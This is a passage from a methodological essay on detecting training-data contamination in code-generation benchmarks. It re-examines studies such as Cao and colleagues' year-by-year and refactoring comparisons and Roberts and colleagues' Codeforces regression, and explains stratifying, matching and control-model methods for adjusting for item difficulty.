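However, they overstate the 2023 result by saying that all models did better on the 2023 functions than on earlier ones. In the table, four of the eight models (CodeLlama, Phind, ChatGLM2 and Copilot) scored lower on 2023 than on at least one earlier year. The functions from after October 2023 are the only group on which every model scored higher than it did on each year from 2018 to 2022.

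Even that result, eight out of eight, is less certain than it looks, because all the models answered the same questions. The increase over each model's 2018 to 2021 average is between 3.7 and 6.3 points. The 95% margin of error for that comparison is about 5.4 points, compared with 6.7 points for two single years, because the average pools four years. The two groups from 2023 also differ by 4 points on average, although both come from the newer repositories.

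ChatGPT-3.5's results are the clearest evidence that the groups are not equally hard. The paper's table gives the end of the model's training data as September 2021, while the text gives May 2021. With either cutoff, the last three groups should all have been new to the model. Yet it completed 28.1% of the 2022 functions and 37.5% of those from after October 2023. This 9.4-point difference is unlikely to be chance, even after allowing for the fact that these groups were picked as the lowest and highest of the three. Direct exposure to the newer files can't explain it, so either the later functions were easier to complete or they contained more old code that was already in the training data. Both possibilities undermine the comparison, and the balance check didn't detect either of them.

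### Complexity as an explanation

Average scores fell by 4.5 points from 2021 to 2022. Cao and colleagues find this reasonable because the 2022 functions are more complex than earlier ones. But the 2023 functions are more complex still, and the average score on them rose back to 37.3%. Complexity can explain the 2022 drop only if it makes the task harder, and in that case something else must have raised the 2023 scores by more than the table shows. Cao and colleagues note that the 2023 result goes against the trend in complexity, but they don't revise their explanation for 2022.

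The paper reports the dip for all models, but ChatGLM2's score rose slightly, from 21.4% to 22.1%. The dip also doesn't seem to come from code being newer than the models' training data, because models that could have seen the 2022 functions lost more than models that mostly could not. CodeLlama, Phind and Copilot, whose training data extends into 2023, lost 6.3 points on average from 2021 to 2022, while the other five lost 3.5. StarChat and WizardCoder are counted among the five because they are fine-tuned versions of StarCoder, whose training data ends in March 2022. Their later cut-off dates come from the data used for fine-tuning.

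Complexity fits the scores poorly, probably because Cao and colleagues measured whole functions, while the models wrote only one statement. The flat and nested functions shown earlier have cognitive complexities of 3 and 6, but both end in `return n`, so a model that sees the rest of either function has an equally easy last line to write. But a simple function can end in a long expression that has many correct forms, only one of which matches the original.

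The difficulty of this task probably depends mostly on the length of the last statement, how far the preceding code determines it, and whether it is a `print`. Cao and colleagues don't report these properties by year. A change in the share of functions that end by returning a variable could move the scores even if average complexity and length stayed the same.

### A change of source

Cao and colleagues took the older functions from The Stack, which covers permissively licensed repositories regardless of popularity. They took the newer ones from GitHub repositories created from April 2022 onwards with more than 50 stars, a sign of popularity. Popular projects may follow standard formatting more closely, which would make the newer functions easier on a task scored by exact match.

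Cao and colleagues mention the star filter but consider it unimportant because more than a million functions from 2023 remained to sample from. A large pool makes the sample more representative of popular repositories, but not of all repositories. The filter also makes 2022 hard to interpret because the change happened during that year. The paper doesn't report how many of the 384 functions came from each source, and in one place it describes the filter as applying only to 2023.

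The new source might explain the higher scores in 2023, but then it should also have raised the 2022 score if many of that year's functions came from popular repositories. Comparing popular repositories with others from the same year would show how much the filter matters.

### Did coding assistants make the newer code easier?

Cao and colleagues suggest that models do better on code from 2023 because AI assistants wrote much of it, and code that one model produced should be easy for another to predict. They cite GitHub as reporting that AI wrote nearly 40% of code in popular languages such as Python. But in June 2022, GitHub (2022) reported that Copilot was writing nearly 40% of the code "in files where it's enabled", which excludes all files written without Copilot. The figure also dates from 2022, the year with the lowest scores, which fits the explanation poorly.

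Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and applied it to GitHub contributions by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the United States by the end of 2024, and less in the other five countries they studied. The US share in 2022 was about 5%, according to Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*. The 2023 share was presumably between the two.

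Scores on functions from after October 2023 were 5.1 points higher than the 2018 to 2021 average. If 15% of the newer functions were AI-written and those functions caused the whole increase, models would have to score 5.1 / 0.15 = 34 points higher on them than on other functions. If the share were 29%, the difference would have to be about 18 points. A difference of that size is possible, since AI assistants tend to write conventional code and the task is to guess one line. But Cao and colleagues didn't identify which functions were AI-written, so they couldn't measure it. Assistants may therefore have contributed to the increase, but they are unlikely to explain all of it.

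Their second piece of evidence is that StarCoder's average perplexity was lowest on the 2023 functions, at 3.37, although its training data ended in March 2022. Exposure to the older functions should have lowered perplexity on those instead, so the result is another sign that the groups differ in something besides exposure. Cao and colleagues reason that the 2023 code was more natural to the models, which therefore did better on it.

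The CoderEval results contradict the second step. StarCoder had its highest perplexity on that benchmark, at 5.17, yet it completed 40.9% of the CoderEval functions and only 34.1% of the functions from 2023. Perplexity, like the complexity metrics, describes the whole function, so it may be a poor predictor of how hard the last statement is to complete.

Low perplexity on the 2023 functions doesn't show that an assistant wrote them, either, because copied code would also have low perplexity. Cao and colleagues consider copying a less likely cause because programmers have always copied code, and perplexity was stable in earlier years. That argument holds only if the functions come from the same kind of repository in every year, and new projects could well contain more copied code than established ones. Cao and colleagues also rule out overlap with The Stack because the new repositories didn't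 exist when its collection ended, but a new repository can contain old code.

The evidence also doesn't fully support their broader conclusion that perplexity and similar metrics can hardly distinguish exposed from clean code, because differences in how predictable the code is could have hidden an effect of exposure.

### HumanEval and CoderEval as clean data

Models averaged 51.1% on HumanEval and 49.2% on CoderEval, higher than on any yearly group. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that curated benchmarks may not mitigate contamination, and that the models' abilities carry over to data curated after the cut-off dates.

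The second conclusion doesn't hold for HumanEval. The benchmark dates from 2021, while seven of the eight cut-off dates fall in 2022 or 2023, when its tasks had already spread to many public repositories. CoderEval is more recent, but its functions come from open-source projects that may be older than the benchmark. Cao and colleagues state that CoderEval appeared after most of the models, but the CoderEval paper came out in February 2023, before seven of the eight release dates in their table.

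Contamination could therefore have raised the scores on both benchmarks, but so could a difference in difficulty. Cao and colleagues' measurements put HumanEval at about the same complexity as the early yearly groups and CoderEval slightly higher, yet the models scored 13 to 15 points higher on both benchmarks than on the functions from 2018 to 2021. HumanEval functions open with a description of the task, which presumably makes the last line easier to guess than in an undocumented function. Whatever the cause, scores in this study can differ by 15 points between two groups with nearly the same average complexity, so similar complexity among the yearly groups is weak evidence that they are equally hard.

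### The refactoring scores

The refactored functions should give the best comparison, because each one has an original with the same purpose and nearly the same code. Cao and colleagues report that changing loops raised every model's score, by up to 11.4 points for Copilot. They conclude that changing a program's structure may not mitigate contamination and can even improve a model's performance.

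The scores suggest that the comparison involves different functions. CodeLlama's score after the loop refactoring is 41.8%, which is impossible with 384 questions because 160 correct answers would give 41.7% and 161 would give 41.9%. With 122 functions, 51 correct answers would give 41.8%.

All 56 yearly scores in the table above fit a denominator of 384. Repeating the calculation for the refactored groups gives the following result.

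| Refactoring | Scores that cannot come from 384 functions | Denominator that fits all eight scores | Reported changes, in points | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap if-branches | 4 of 8 | 174 | −3.4 to +4.6 | +0.7 |
| Change loop type | 6 of 8 | 122 | +1.7 to +11.4 | +5.5 |
| Rename with synonyms | 6 of 8 | 275 | −1.4 to +3.7 | +0.4 |
| Add unused parameters | 5 of 8 | 381 | −7.2 to 0.0 | −1.9 |
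| Add decorators | none | 384 | −15.9 to −1.9 | −7.6 |

These denominators are inferred from rounding, since Cao and colleagues don't report the group sizes. Multiples of 122 and 174 below 384 also fit, but only if all eight counts happen to share a factor. An accidental fit is unlikely for the two smallest groups. A random score with one decimal place fits a denominator of 122 only about 12% of the time, so all eight would fit about once in 20 million cases. For 174, the figure is about once in a million. An accidental fit is more likely for 275 and 381, so those two denominators are less certain.

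The sizes also make sense. Any function can have a decorator, and nearly any can take an extra parameter, but only some contain a loop or an if-statement. Cao and colleagues write that they skipped refactoring a function if the operation didn't apply. They could have either left the function in the group unchanged or dropped it, and the denominators suggest they dropped it.

If so, they compared the score on 122 rewritten functions with loops to the score on all 384 originals, including 262 functions that aren't in the rewritten group. Copilot completed 205 of the 384 originals (53.4%) and 79 of the 122 rewritten functions (64.8%). Suppose it had also completed 79 of those 122 before the rewrite, and therefore 126 of the other 262 (48.1%). Then changing the loops would have had no effect on the score, and the reported 11.4-point difference would come entirely from comparing different functions.

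Functions with loops may well be easier to finish, because many of them build up a result and return it. Even a random sample of 122 of the 384 functions could differ from the full group by about 7 points. The model's familiarity with the code doesn't explain the gain any better. *CODECLEANER* found that changing loops had only a small effect on a common measure of how familiar code is to a model, while renaming and decorators had much larger effects.

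The same problem affects the results for if-statements and renaming. Cao and colleagues state that renaming lowers scores, but in their table four models improved, three got worse and one stayed the same. If the renamed group has 275 functions, even the direction of the true effect is unknown.

### Which findings survive

The results for decorators still hold because both scores cover all 384 functions. Every model did worse, with losses ranging from 7 functions for ChatGLM2 to 61 for WizardCoder. The results for extra parameters are almost as reliable, since at most three functions are missing. Copilot lost about 7 points, and the other models lost 2 points or less. But neither result measures contamination by itself, because the added code may have disrupted recall or may have distracted the models. Telling these apart would require making the same additions to functions the models had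 not seen.

The published version of the follow-up leaves the same ambiguity. *CodeCleaner* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance fell by an average of 19% after refactoring and that overlap with the training data fell by 75%, compared with 65% in the preprint. The two overlap figures are probably the same result, because a fall from 87% to 22% is 65 percentage points, or 75% of the original overlap.

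These models also showed no general drop on code from after their cut-off dates, but easier new functions could have hidden an effect of exposure. Exposure also doesn't always raise scores. *Rethinking the effects of data contamination in Code Intelligence* (2025) found that some forms of contamination had no effect on the models it tested.

Most of the remaining questions need little new data:

1. For the refactorings, Cao and colleagues could compare each rewritten function with its own original. They already have the models' answers to all 384 originals, so this requires no new model runs.
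2. To test the effect of the source, they could draw functions from 2018 to 2021 out of repositories that were new and had more than 50 stars at the time. If scores on these functions match those from 2023, the change of source explains the rise.
3. To test whether assistants explain it, they could run a classifier like the one by Daniotti and colleagues on the 2023 functions and compare scores on AI-written and human-written ones. A search of The Stack for close matches would do the same for copied code.
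4. To check difficulty on the actual task, they could classify the last statements by type and length, and compare the years within each class.

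## Adjusting for difficulty by stratifying, matching and regression

If a balance check shows that one group is easier, researchers can still compare the groups after adjusting for the difference. No adjustment can correct for properties that nobody measured. Stratifying assumes only that items in the same class are equally hard, while regression also assumes a particular mathematical relation between difficulty and score.

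### Reweighting to a common mix

To stratify, researchers sort both groups into classes by difficulty, compare the scores within each class and average the differences with one set of weights. If w_k is the weight of class k,

adjusted gap = Σ w_k × [S_k(E) − S_k(C)]

The table applies this to the earlier false alarm and missed case, with simple and complex items weighted 50% each. In the missed case, exposure is assumed to add 10 points to both kinds of item.

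| Case | Group | Simple items | Score, simple | Score, complex | Raw score | Reweighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | Old | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 60% |
| False alarm | New | 25% | 80% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Missed case | Old | 50% | 90% | 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Missed case | New | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% | 60% |

The false gap of 20 points disappears, and the hidden effect of 10 points appears.

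The choice of weights affects the adjusted gap if exposure helps more on some items than on others. Suppose exposure adds 4 points on simple items and 16 on complex ones. The adjusted gap is then 10 points with equal weights but 7 if 75% of the weight is on simple items. To estimate how much exposure raised the exposed group's score, researchers should weight by that group's own mix of simple and complex items.

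Reweighting also reduces precision. If each group in the false-alarm example has 384 items, only 96 of the new items are simple, and they would carry 75% of the weight. The margin of error on the new group's score would grow from 5.0 to 6.2 points.

### Difficulty labels on contest problems

Contest sites label their problems by difficulty, and researchers can use these labels as classes. In LiveCodeBench, Jain and colleagues use LeetCode's labels of easy, medium and hard, and assign the same labels to AtCoder and Codeforces problems from their numerical ratings. They also limit difficulty by collecting AtCoder problems only from beginner contests and excluding any problem rated above 500.

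By these labels, the mix of difficulties hardly changed in September 2023. The share of easy problems rose from 35% to 36% and that of medium ones fell from 43% to 39%, alongside the small rise in hard problems mentioned earlier. A model that solves 80% of easy problems, 30% of medium ones and 5% of hard ones would lose only 0.6 points from this shift.

A difficulty label doesn't mean the same thing on every site. "Hard" covers 29% of the AtCoder problems and 18% of the LeetCode ones, so researchers should compare problems with the same label from the same site. This makes the groups very small. LiveCodeBench has about 40 LeetCode problems for every two months, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Only about seven of the 40 are hard.

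Testing every model only on problems released after the latest cut-off date makes the ranking fair, even if those problems are unusually hard, because all the models face the same items. It does not make scores from two different release windows comparable. Codestral, a model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems from May 2023 to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones, and some of that 8.2-point gap could come from a difference in difficulty.

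In *Large Language Models Exhibit Limited Reasoning Ability on Coding Problems*, Jo, Engelmann and Choi (2025) compared older and newer questions within each difficulty label. They gave GPT-4o 1,191 LeetCode questions and plotted its success against question number, which follows the order in which LeetCode added the questions. GPT-4o solved 77% of easy questions, 64% of medium ones and 48% of hard ones. Among medium and hard questions, it failed more often on the newer ones. Jo and colleagues attribute this to memorisation.

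The labels rule out the possibility that newer questions are more often labelled hard, but not that medium questions have become harder over the years. Jo and colleagues could have checked this, at least roughly, because LeetCode records how many submitted solutions to each question were accepted. They also didn't use the model's cut-off date, which Jain and colleagues list as October 2023. A fall in scores around that date would be more specific evidence of exposure than a gradual decline.

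### Matching item by item

Matching replaces broad classes with individual comparisons. For each exposed item, researchers look for a clean item that is nearly the same in every measured property:

1. Require the same category where categories matter, such as the site, the type of task and the main library. For topic, they can use the site's tags or embeddings of the task descriptions.
2. Among the remaining candidates, choose the one closest in length, cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. Dividing each property by its standard deviation stops the one with the largest numbers from dominating.
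3. Reject the pair if it differs by more than a limit set in advance, such as 0.2 standard deviations.
4. Repeat the balance check on the matched items, and only then look at the scores.

When there are many properties, few items agree on all of them, so researchers can match on the propensity score instead. This is the estimated probability p that an item with given properties belongs to the exposed group, which the classifier test described earlier produces. Rather than forming pairs, researchers can also weight each clean item by p / (1 − p), which makes the clean group resemble the exposed one. For matching or weighting, the classifier should use only properties that could affect the score. If it uses a harmless formatting change that separates the years perfectly, no item will have a match.

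Some items have no counterpart in the other group, such as a clean item that calls a library no exposed item uses. Researchers lose little by dropping clean items like this, because they want to know what exposure did to the exposed group. Dropping exposed items is a bigger loss. If 10% of the exposed items have no counterpart, an unexposed model might have solved all or none of them, so the effect on the whole group is uncertain by 10 percentage points before any sampling error. Researchers should report a result for the other 90% and describe the items they left out.

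In the output-prediction data of Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues, only the Medium band contains functions from both sets of benchmarks. A regression would also produce estimates for the other bands, but only by extrapolating, because one set has no data there.

### Old and new issues from the same repositories

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real problems in large programs. Each item is a GitHub issue, and the model must write a patch that passes the project's tests. The reference solution, called the gold patch, is the developers' own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 items that people screened for quality.

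Direct evidence shows that models have been exposed to these items. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) cites a study in which leading models reproduced SWE-bench gold patches far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. It also cites OpenAI tests in which every leading model examined could reproduce gold patches or exact problem details for some SWE-bench Verified items. Neither finding shows how many points exposure adds to a score.

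*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He et al., 2025) collected 1,319 issues from January 2024 to April 2025. The best agent tested, OpenHands running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resolved 19.25% of them, compared with 43.20% of SWE-bench Verified under the same settings.

Zhang and colleagues then split the new issues by repository. The agent resolved 22.96% of the 216 issues from repositories that also appear in SWE-bench and 18.89% of the other 1,103. They think this supports the idea that agents are overfitted to the SWE-bench repositories, but the margin of error on the 4-point difference is about 6 points.

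The split is more useful as a rough form of matching. Restricting the new issues to SWE-bench repositories reduces the gap with SWE-bench Verified from 24 points to 20. The match is incomplete because four projects (matplotlib, pylint, Sphinx and xarray) supply 210 of the 216 issues, and Django, which supplies nearly half of Verified, supplies none.

Patch size may explain more. The agent resolved 48% of the new issues whose gold patch changes fewer than five lines in a single file. It resolved under 10% of those whose patch touches at least three files or more than 100 lines, and none of those whose patch touches seven or more files. The median gold patch for the new issues changes 24 lines in two files. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), which covers several programming languages, also found that success falls as patches get longer and touch more files.

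Zhang and colleagues did not adjust the comparison with Verified for patch size. Suppose the agent would solve 48% of the Verified tasks with the smallest patches and 25% of the rest. For patch size alone to explain its 43.20% solve rate on Verified, about 79% of the tasks there would have to be in the smallest class.

Patch size is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) point out in *SWE-rebench* that a change to many files can be a simple repeated edit, while a change to one file can come with a vague description or poor tests.

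The most closely matched comparison is among the new issues, which were all collected the same way. Some predate Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cut-off date in autumn 2024, and others came after it. The agent's success rate stayed fairly stable from quarter to quarter, dipping slightly at the end of 2024 and recovering in early 2025. Ordinary exposure to a project's history therefore seems to have helped little, though SWE-bench Verified may have been far more prominent in the training data.

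### Regression with a measure of exposure

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, compared old and new problems and also measured how widely each problem had spread. They collected problems that Codeforces published from 2010 to June 2023. Of these, 6,738 came from before the September 2021 cut-off of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 1,378 came from after it. Each model wrote one program per problem, which was scored by the share of test cases it passed.

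For difficulty, they used the rating that Codeforces gives each problem. For exposure, they used "GitHub presence", the logarithm of the number of times that a problem's name or ID appeared in public repositories mentioning Codeforces. They counted these mentions in July 2023. If p is the chance of passing a test case, their regression is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × difficulty + c × presence

with separate values of a, b and c for each period. The quantity p / (1 − p) is called the odds. Raising a property by one unit multiplies the odds by e^b or e^c, called the odds ratio, so an odds ratio of 1 means no association. The brackets contain the reported 95% confidence intervals.

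| Model | Property | Odds ratio, before cut-off | Odds ratio, after cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GitHub presence | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-4 | Difficulty | 0.084 (0.082–0.087) | 0.204 (0.183–0.228) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | GitHub presence | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Difficulty | 0.115 (0.112–0.119) | 0.228 (0.202–0.257) |

GPT-4 did better on older problems that were more common on GitHub, even at the same difficulty rating. For newer problems, the association disappeared.

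This is stronger evidence than a fall in the average score, which anything that made newer problems harder could cause. If popular problems were easier in ways that the rating misses, success should be linked to GitHub presence both before and after the cut-off. Explaining the GPT-4 result without exposure would require a property that is associated with both popularity and success before the cut-off but not after it.

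The presence effect is small, however. If presence is a natural logarithm, a hundred times as many mentions multiply the odds by 1.22, which would raise a pass rate of 30% to about 34%. GPT-4's overall pass rate was 37% before the cut-off and 16% after it, according to *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, the version of the study published in 2024. The count of mentions is only a rough measure of exposure, so exposure could have helped the model more than this estimate suggests. But the regression doesn't show that differences in exposure caused the whole 21-point drop.

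The difficulty coefficients show that the drop was largest for easier problems. The fitted constants give sensible pass rates only if difficulty is the natural logarithm of the rating. Under that assumption, and with presence set to zero, GPT-4's fitted pass rate fell from 58% to 38% for problems rated 1000 and from 20% to 17% for those rated 2000, but rose from 8% to 10% for those rated 3000. An adjustment that assumed the same drop at every rating would miss this pattern.

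### How well the result holds up

An association that is significant before the cut-off but not after it may not have changed, so the two slopes should be compared directly. Based on the reported intervals, the slopes differ by 5.7 standard errors for GPT-4 but only 1.3 for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The preprint describes both changes as significant and concludes that both models were exposed, but the published version limits its conclusion to GPT-4.

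Even the 5.7 is too high, because the regression treats all test cases as independent. The test cases for one problem all run the same program, which often fails most of them for the same reason. If they were independent, the log-likelihood would be between about −2 and −3 per problem, but the reported value before the cut-off is −9.2. The standard error should therefore be about four times as large before the cut-off and up to 2.2 times as large after it. This puts the difference for GPT-4 between 2.2 and 3.4 standard errors. The difference probably isn't due to chance, but the evidence is much weaker than the narrow intervals suggest.

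The periods also differ in length, as the older problems span 11 years while the newer ones had at most 22 months to spread on GitHub before the count. Among older problems, high presence may partly reflect age, and problems from 2011 may be easier for a model than problems from 2021 with the same rating. That would link presence to model performance mainly before the cut-off. Roberts and colleagues could test this by using only problems from the two years before the cut-off and counting only mentions from each problem's first year.

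The tests also changed after the cut-off. Codeforces has public test cases, which appear in the problem description, and private ones. The median public input grew from 18 to 38 characters, and the median private input from 21 to 27. In several of the newer problems printed in the published version, one input contains many small cases, so a program has to get all of them right to pass. About 92% of the older problems have usable private tests, compared with 59% of the newer ones. These changes affect the average pass rate more directly than they affect its link with presence. Roberts and colleagues found the same pattern for presence when they analysed public and private tests separately.

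The published version adds a balance check on difficulty, but the check could hardly have detected an imbalance. It sorts the problems into four classes by rating quartile and runs a chi-squared test on shares instead of counts. If the shares add up to 1, the statistic would be only about 3 even if every newer problem fell into the hardest quarter, well below the 7.8 needed for significance. Multiplying the reported statistic of 0.073 by the 1,378 newer problems gives about 100, which is highly significant. The share of newer problems in each quarter must typically differ from the share of older ones by about 7 percentage points. The regression adjusts for the rating, but the raw pass rates are not comparable.

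Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles, provided a second dataset. For GPT-4, presence had an odds ratio of 1.478 across 765 older puzzles. Neither model solved any of the 72 newer puzzles, so the data can't show whether success on them depends on presence. The reported odds ratio of 1.000 for them has an infinite confidence interval, so it isn't evidence that the association disappeared.

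### Choosing a measure of difficulty

All these methods depend on the measure of difficulty. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Contest rating | Comes from people's results on a new problem | The scale can drift as contestants change or use AI |
| Site label | Easy to obtain | Coarse, and differs between sites |
| Share of accepted solutions | Finer than a label | Depends on who tries the problem, and later users can look up solutions |
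| Estimated time to solve | Works for tasks without a contest | People misjudge how long tasks take |
| Code metrics | Need no human judgement | Miss vague descriptions and the idea needed to find a solution |

Contest ratings are usually the best measure of difficulty where they exist. In the data of Roberts and colleagues, they strongly predict GPT-4's success even after the cut-off, so problems that are hard for people were also hard for the model. But when success is measured on public tests alone, the rating does not significantly predict it after the cut-off (odds ratio 0.834, confidence interval 0.624 to 1.116).

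For repository tasks, researchers often use time estimates to measure difficulty. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that annotators of SWE-bench Verified underestimated how long contractors needed for the easiest tasks. This is probably partly because the estimates assume an engineer who already knows the code. An error that is larger for easy tasks than for hard ones distorts an adjustment even if the estimates rank the tasks correctly.

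Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict whether a task takes more than an hour. It was right for 81% of 413 validation examples, only modestly better than the 76% it would have gotten right by always guessing "less than an hour."

### Adjustments that remove the effect

A difficulty measure must not depend on exposure. The LM-CC metric described earlier does if researchers compute it with an exposed model, because memorised code then gets a lower LM-CC value. Suppose exposure raises the benchmark score by 10 points and lowers LM-CC by 3 units, and each extra unit of LM-CC normally lowers the benchmark score by 2 points. The adjustment then attributes 6 of the 10 points to easier code, leaving an adjusted gap of only 4. Researchers can avoid this by computing LM-CC with a model that has been exposed to neither group.

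Other measures of difficulty carry the same risk. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicts the difficulty of agent tasks partly from a language model's ratings of features such as test complexity. A model that has memorised a task may rate it as easier. Adjusting for a problem's popularity on GitHub, as a sign of how easy it is, would remove the variation in exposure that Roberts and colleagues used.

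An item's date determines which group it belongs to, so matching items by month leaves little to compare, because almost every month contains only exposed items or only clean ones. Researchers can instead fit a gradual trend over time and look for a sudden drop at the cut-off date. This works only if nothing else changed at that date. In the study by Cao and colleagues, the switch to popular repositories came in April 2022, one month after StarCoder's cut-off date, so a sudden change in performance around that time could have come from either the switch or the cut-off.

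### How large a hidden difference would have to be

After any adjustment, the groups may still differ in something that nobody measured. Sensitivity analysis calculates how large such a difference would have to be to explain the remaining gap. If the property is one that an item either has or lacks, the gap it produces is the difference in how common it is between the groups multiplied by its effect on the score, as with the simple items in the false alarm.

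Suppose the adjusted gap is 8 points. A property that lowers the score by 20 points would explain the gap if it were 40 percentage points more common in the clean group. A property that lowers the score by 40 points would need to be only 20 percentage points more common. If the margin of error is 6 points, the true gap could be as small as 2 points, and the first property would explain it by being only 10 percentage points more common.

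Researchers can judge whether the assumed effect of a hidden property is realistic by comparing it with the effects of the properties they measured. A hidden property that moved the gap by 8 points would be surprising if adjusting for complexity, length and topic together moved it by only 1 point, but not if adjusting for complexity alone moved it by 6.

When SWE-bench Verified was compared with newer issues from the same repositories, a gap of 20 points remained. Some of the newer issues may be impossible to solve because the description leaves out something essential or the tests reject correct fixes. If Verified contains no such issues, they would have to make up 47% of the newer issues to account for the whole gap, or about 30% at the lower end of the confidence interval.

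When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, it removed about 68% of the tasks its annotators screened, mostly for unclear descriptions or unfair tests, though many of the removed tasks were probably still solvable. The newer issues had no comparable human screening, and Badertdinov and colleagues warn that automated collection can lower scores for this reason. The lack of screening could explain much of the 20-point gap, even though there is direct evidence that models have seen SWE-bench Verified.

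## Comparing with models and languages that had less exposure

A control model, one that saw neither group in training, can account even for differences that nobody measured, because whatever makes the exposed items easier should make them easier for the control too. The control's score gap estimates the difficulty difference. Subtracting it from the exposed model's gap leaves an estimate of the exposure effect, which statisticians call a difference in differences:

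[S(E) − S(C)] − [S_control(E) − S_control(C)]

This comparison works only if the two models would show the same gap without exposure. Models of unequal strength often wouldn't, because harder items can lower their scores by different amounts. In the false-alarm example, the weaker model had a gap of 20 points and the stronger one a gap of 5, though neither had been exposed to any of the items. With the stronger model as the control, the difference in differences would be 15 points, none of it due to exposure.

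Some of that error comes from the percentage scale, because differences between scores shrink near 0% and 100%. Comparing odds instead reduces the error. The weaker model's odds of success are 2.33 times as high on the old group as on the new one, and the stronger model's are 1.76 times as high. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1.32, where 1 would mean no exposure effect. Starting from a score of 50%, a ratio of 1.32 corresponds to about 7 points, roughly half the error on the percentage scale.

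### A control trained on different code

Riddell and colleagues tested whether the MBPP items with matches in The Stack were simply easy. StarCoderBase-15.5B trained on The Stack, where their search had found a perfect match for 104 of the 500 items. The control, CodeGen-NL-16B, trained on the Pile, which had matches for only 18 items, two of them among the 104. The paper gives CodeGen-NL's scores on the 104 items and on the whole benchmark (19.6%), so its score on the rest can be calculated.

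| Model | 104 matched items | 396 other items | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% | 37.3 | 4.82 |
| CodeGen-NL-16B | 11.5% | 21.7% | −10.2 | 0.47 |

The control model did worse on the matched items, so those items don't seem to be easy. The difference in differences is 47.5 points, which is larger than StarCoderBase's gap. Its margin of error is about 12 points if the two models' answers are independent.

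Comparing odds is a useful check because CodeGen-NL scores so low. StarCoderBase's odds of success were 1.8 times CodeGen-NL's on the other items and 19 times CodeGen-NL's on the matched items, so its advantage was 10 times as large on the matched items (95% interval roughly 5 to 23). If StarCoderBase's odds had fallen by the same factor as CodeGen-NL's, it would have scored 19% on the matched items instead of 71%. The corresponding prediction on the percentage scale is 24%, so the conclusion is the same on either scale.

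The 18 items with matches in the Pile also had little effect on the control's gap. CodeGen-NL's scores imply that it solved nine of them. Leaving out all 18 puts its gap between −8.5 and −11 points, depending on how it did on the two shared items.

The size of the effect is harder to believe. StarCoderBase solved 74 of the 104 items. Judging by the control, it would have solved about 25 without exposure, so exposure would have to account for about 49. But some of the 104 matches are false, and Zhou and colleagues confirmed only four leaked items in all of MBPP. Their search probably missed some copies, but it would have had to miss a great many for exposure to explain a difference this large.

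The two models may also differ in which items are hard for them. StarCoderBase learned mainly from code, while the Pile is a general collection that includes code. A code model may be especially good at short, conventional functions, which are also the most likely to have a match. Some of the 47.5 points could then reflect familiarity with ordinary Python rather than recall of MBPP solutions. A model trained on The Stack without the matched files would be a better control.

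Swapping the roles of the two models gives a less dramatic result. CodeGen-NL solved 50% of the 18 items with matches in the Pile and 18.5% of the others, a gap of 31.5 points. StarCoderBase, now the control, also did better on those 18 items, solving 55.6% of them against 41.1% of the others. This 14.5-point difference suggests that almost half of CodeGen-NL's gap would be due to the matched items being easier. With only 18 such items, the margin of error on the remaining 17 points is about 33 points.

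HumanEval doesn't offer a control of this kind. 31 of its items have matches in The Stack and 20 have matches in the Pile, including 16 with matches in both. If a model trained on The Stack and a model trained on the Pile both gain from exposure to the same items, subtracting one model's gap from the other's removes the effect the researchers want to measure. Only 15 items have a match in The Stack alone, and a score on 15 items has a margin of error of up to 25 percentage points.

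### Controls with later cut-off dates

A model that could have seen both groups can also serve as a control if exposure helps it about equally on both. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Can Large Language Models Reason About Complex Execution Paths?*, using solutions to 210 LeetCode problems. They gave models the sequence of statements a program had executed and asked for an input that would make the program take exactly the same path.

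The results are split at October 2023, the cut-off date of o3-mini. The other models' cut-off dates fall after April 2024, when program collection ended. The table shows how often each model reproduced the whole path, and the share of its statements that the model's input followed before leaving the path.

| Model | Whole path, before | Whole path, after | Statements, before | Statements, after |
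|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 52.8% | 46.9% | 48.0% | 31.8% |
| o4-mini | 67.6% | 51.6% | 60.3% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.2% | 59.4% | 62.6% | 46.9% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55.8% | 48.4% | 48.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-thinking | 66.4% | 66.7% | 55.9% | 48.5% |

o3-mini's score dropped 5.9 points, while the four controls lost 7.2 points on average, so the difference in differences is −1.3 points. Contamination would make it positive, although o3-mini's drop looks like mild contamination when considered alone. Three of the four controls also dropped, and their later scores were 76%, 91% and 87% of their earlier ones, compared with 89% for o3-mini. The drops in the share of statements are even more alike, at 16.2 points for o3-mini and between 15.7 and 17.4 for the same three controls.

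Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to harder paths, whose average length rose from 220 to 289 statements. This fits their finding that, for most path lengths above 50 branch decisions, even the strongest models reproduced fewer than 40% of paths. But they didn't compare old and new paths of similar length, and a few very long paths can raise an average substantially.

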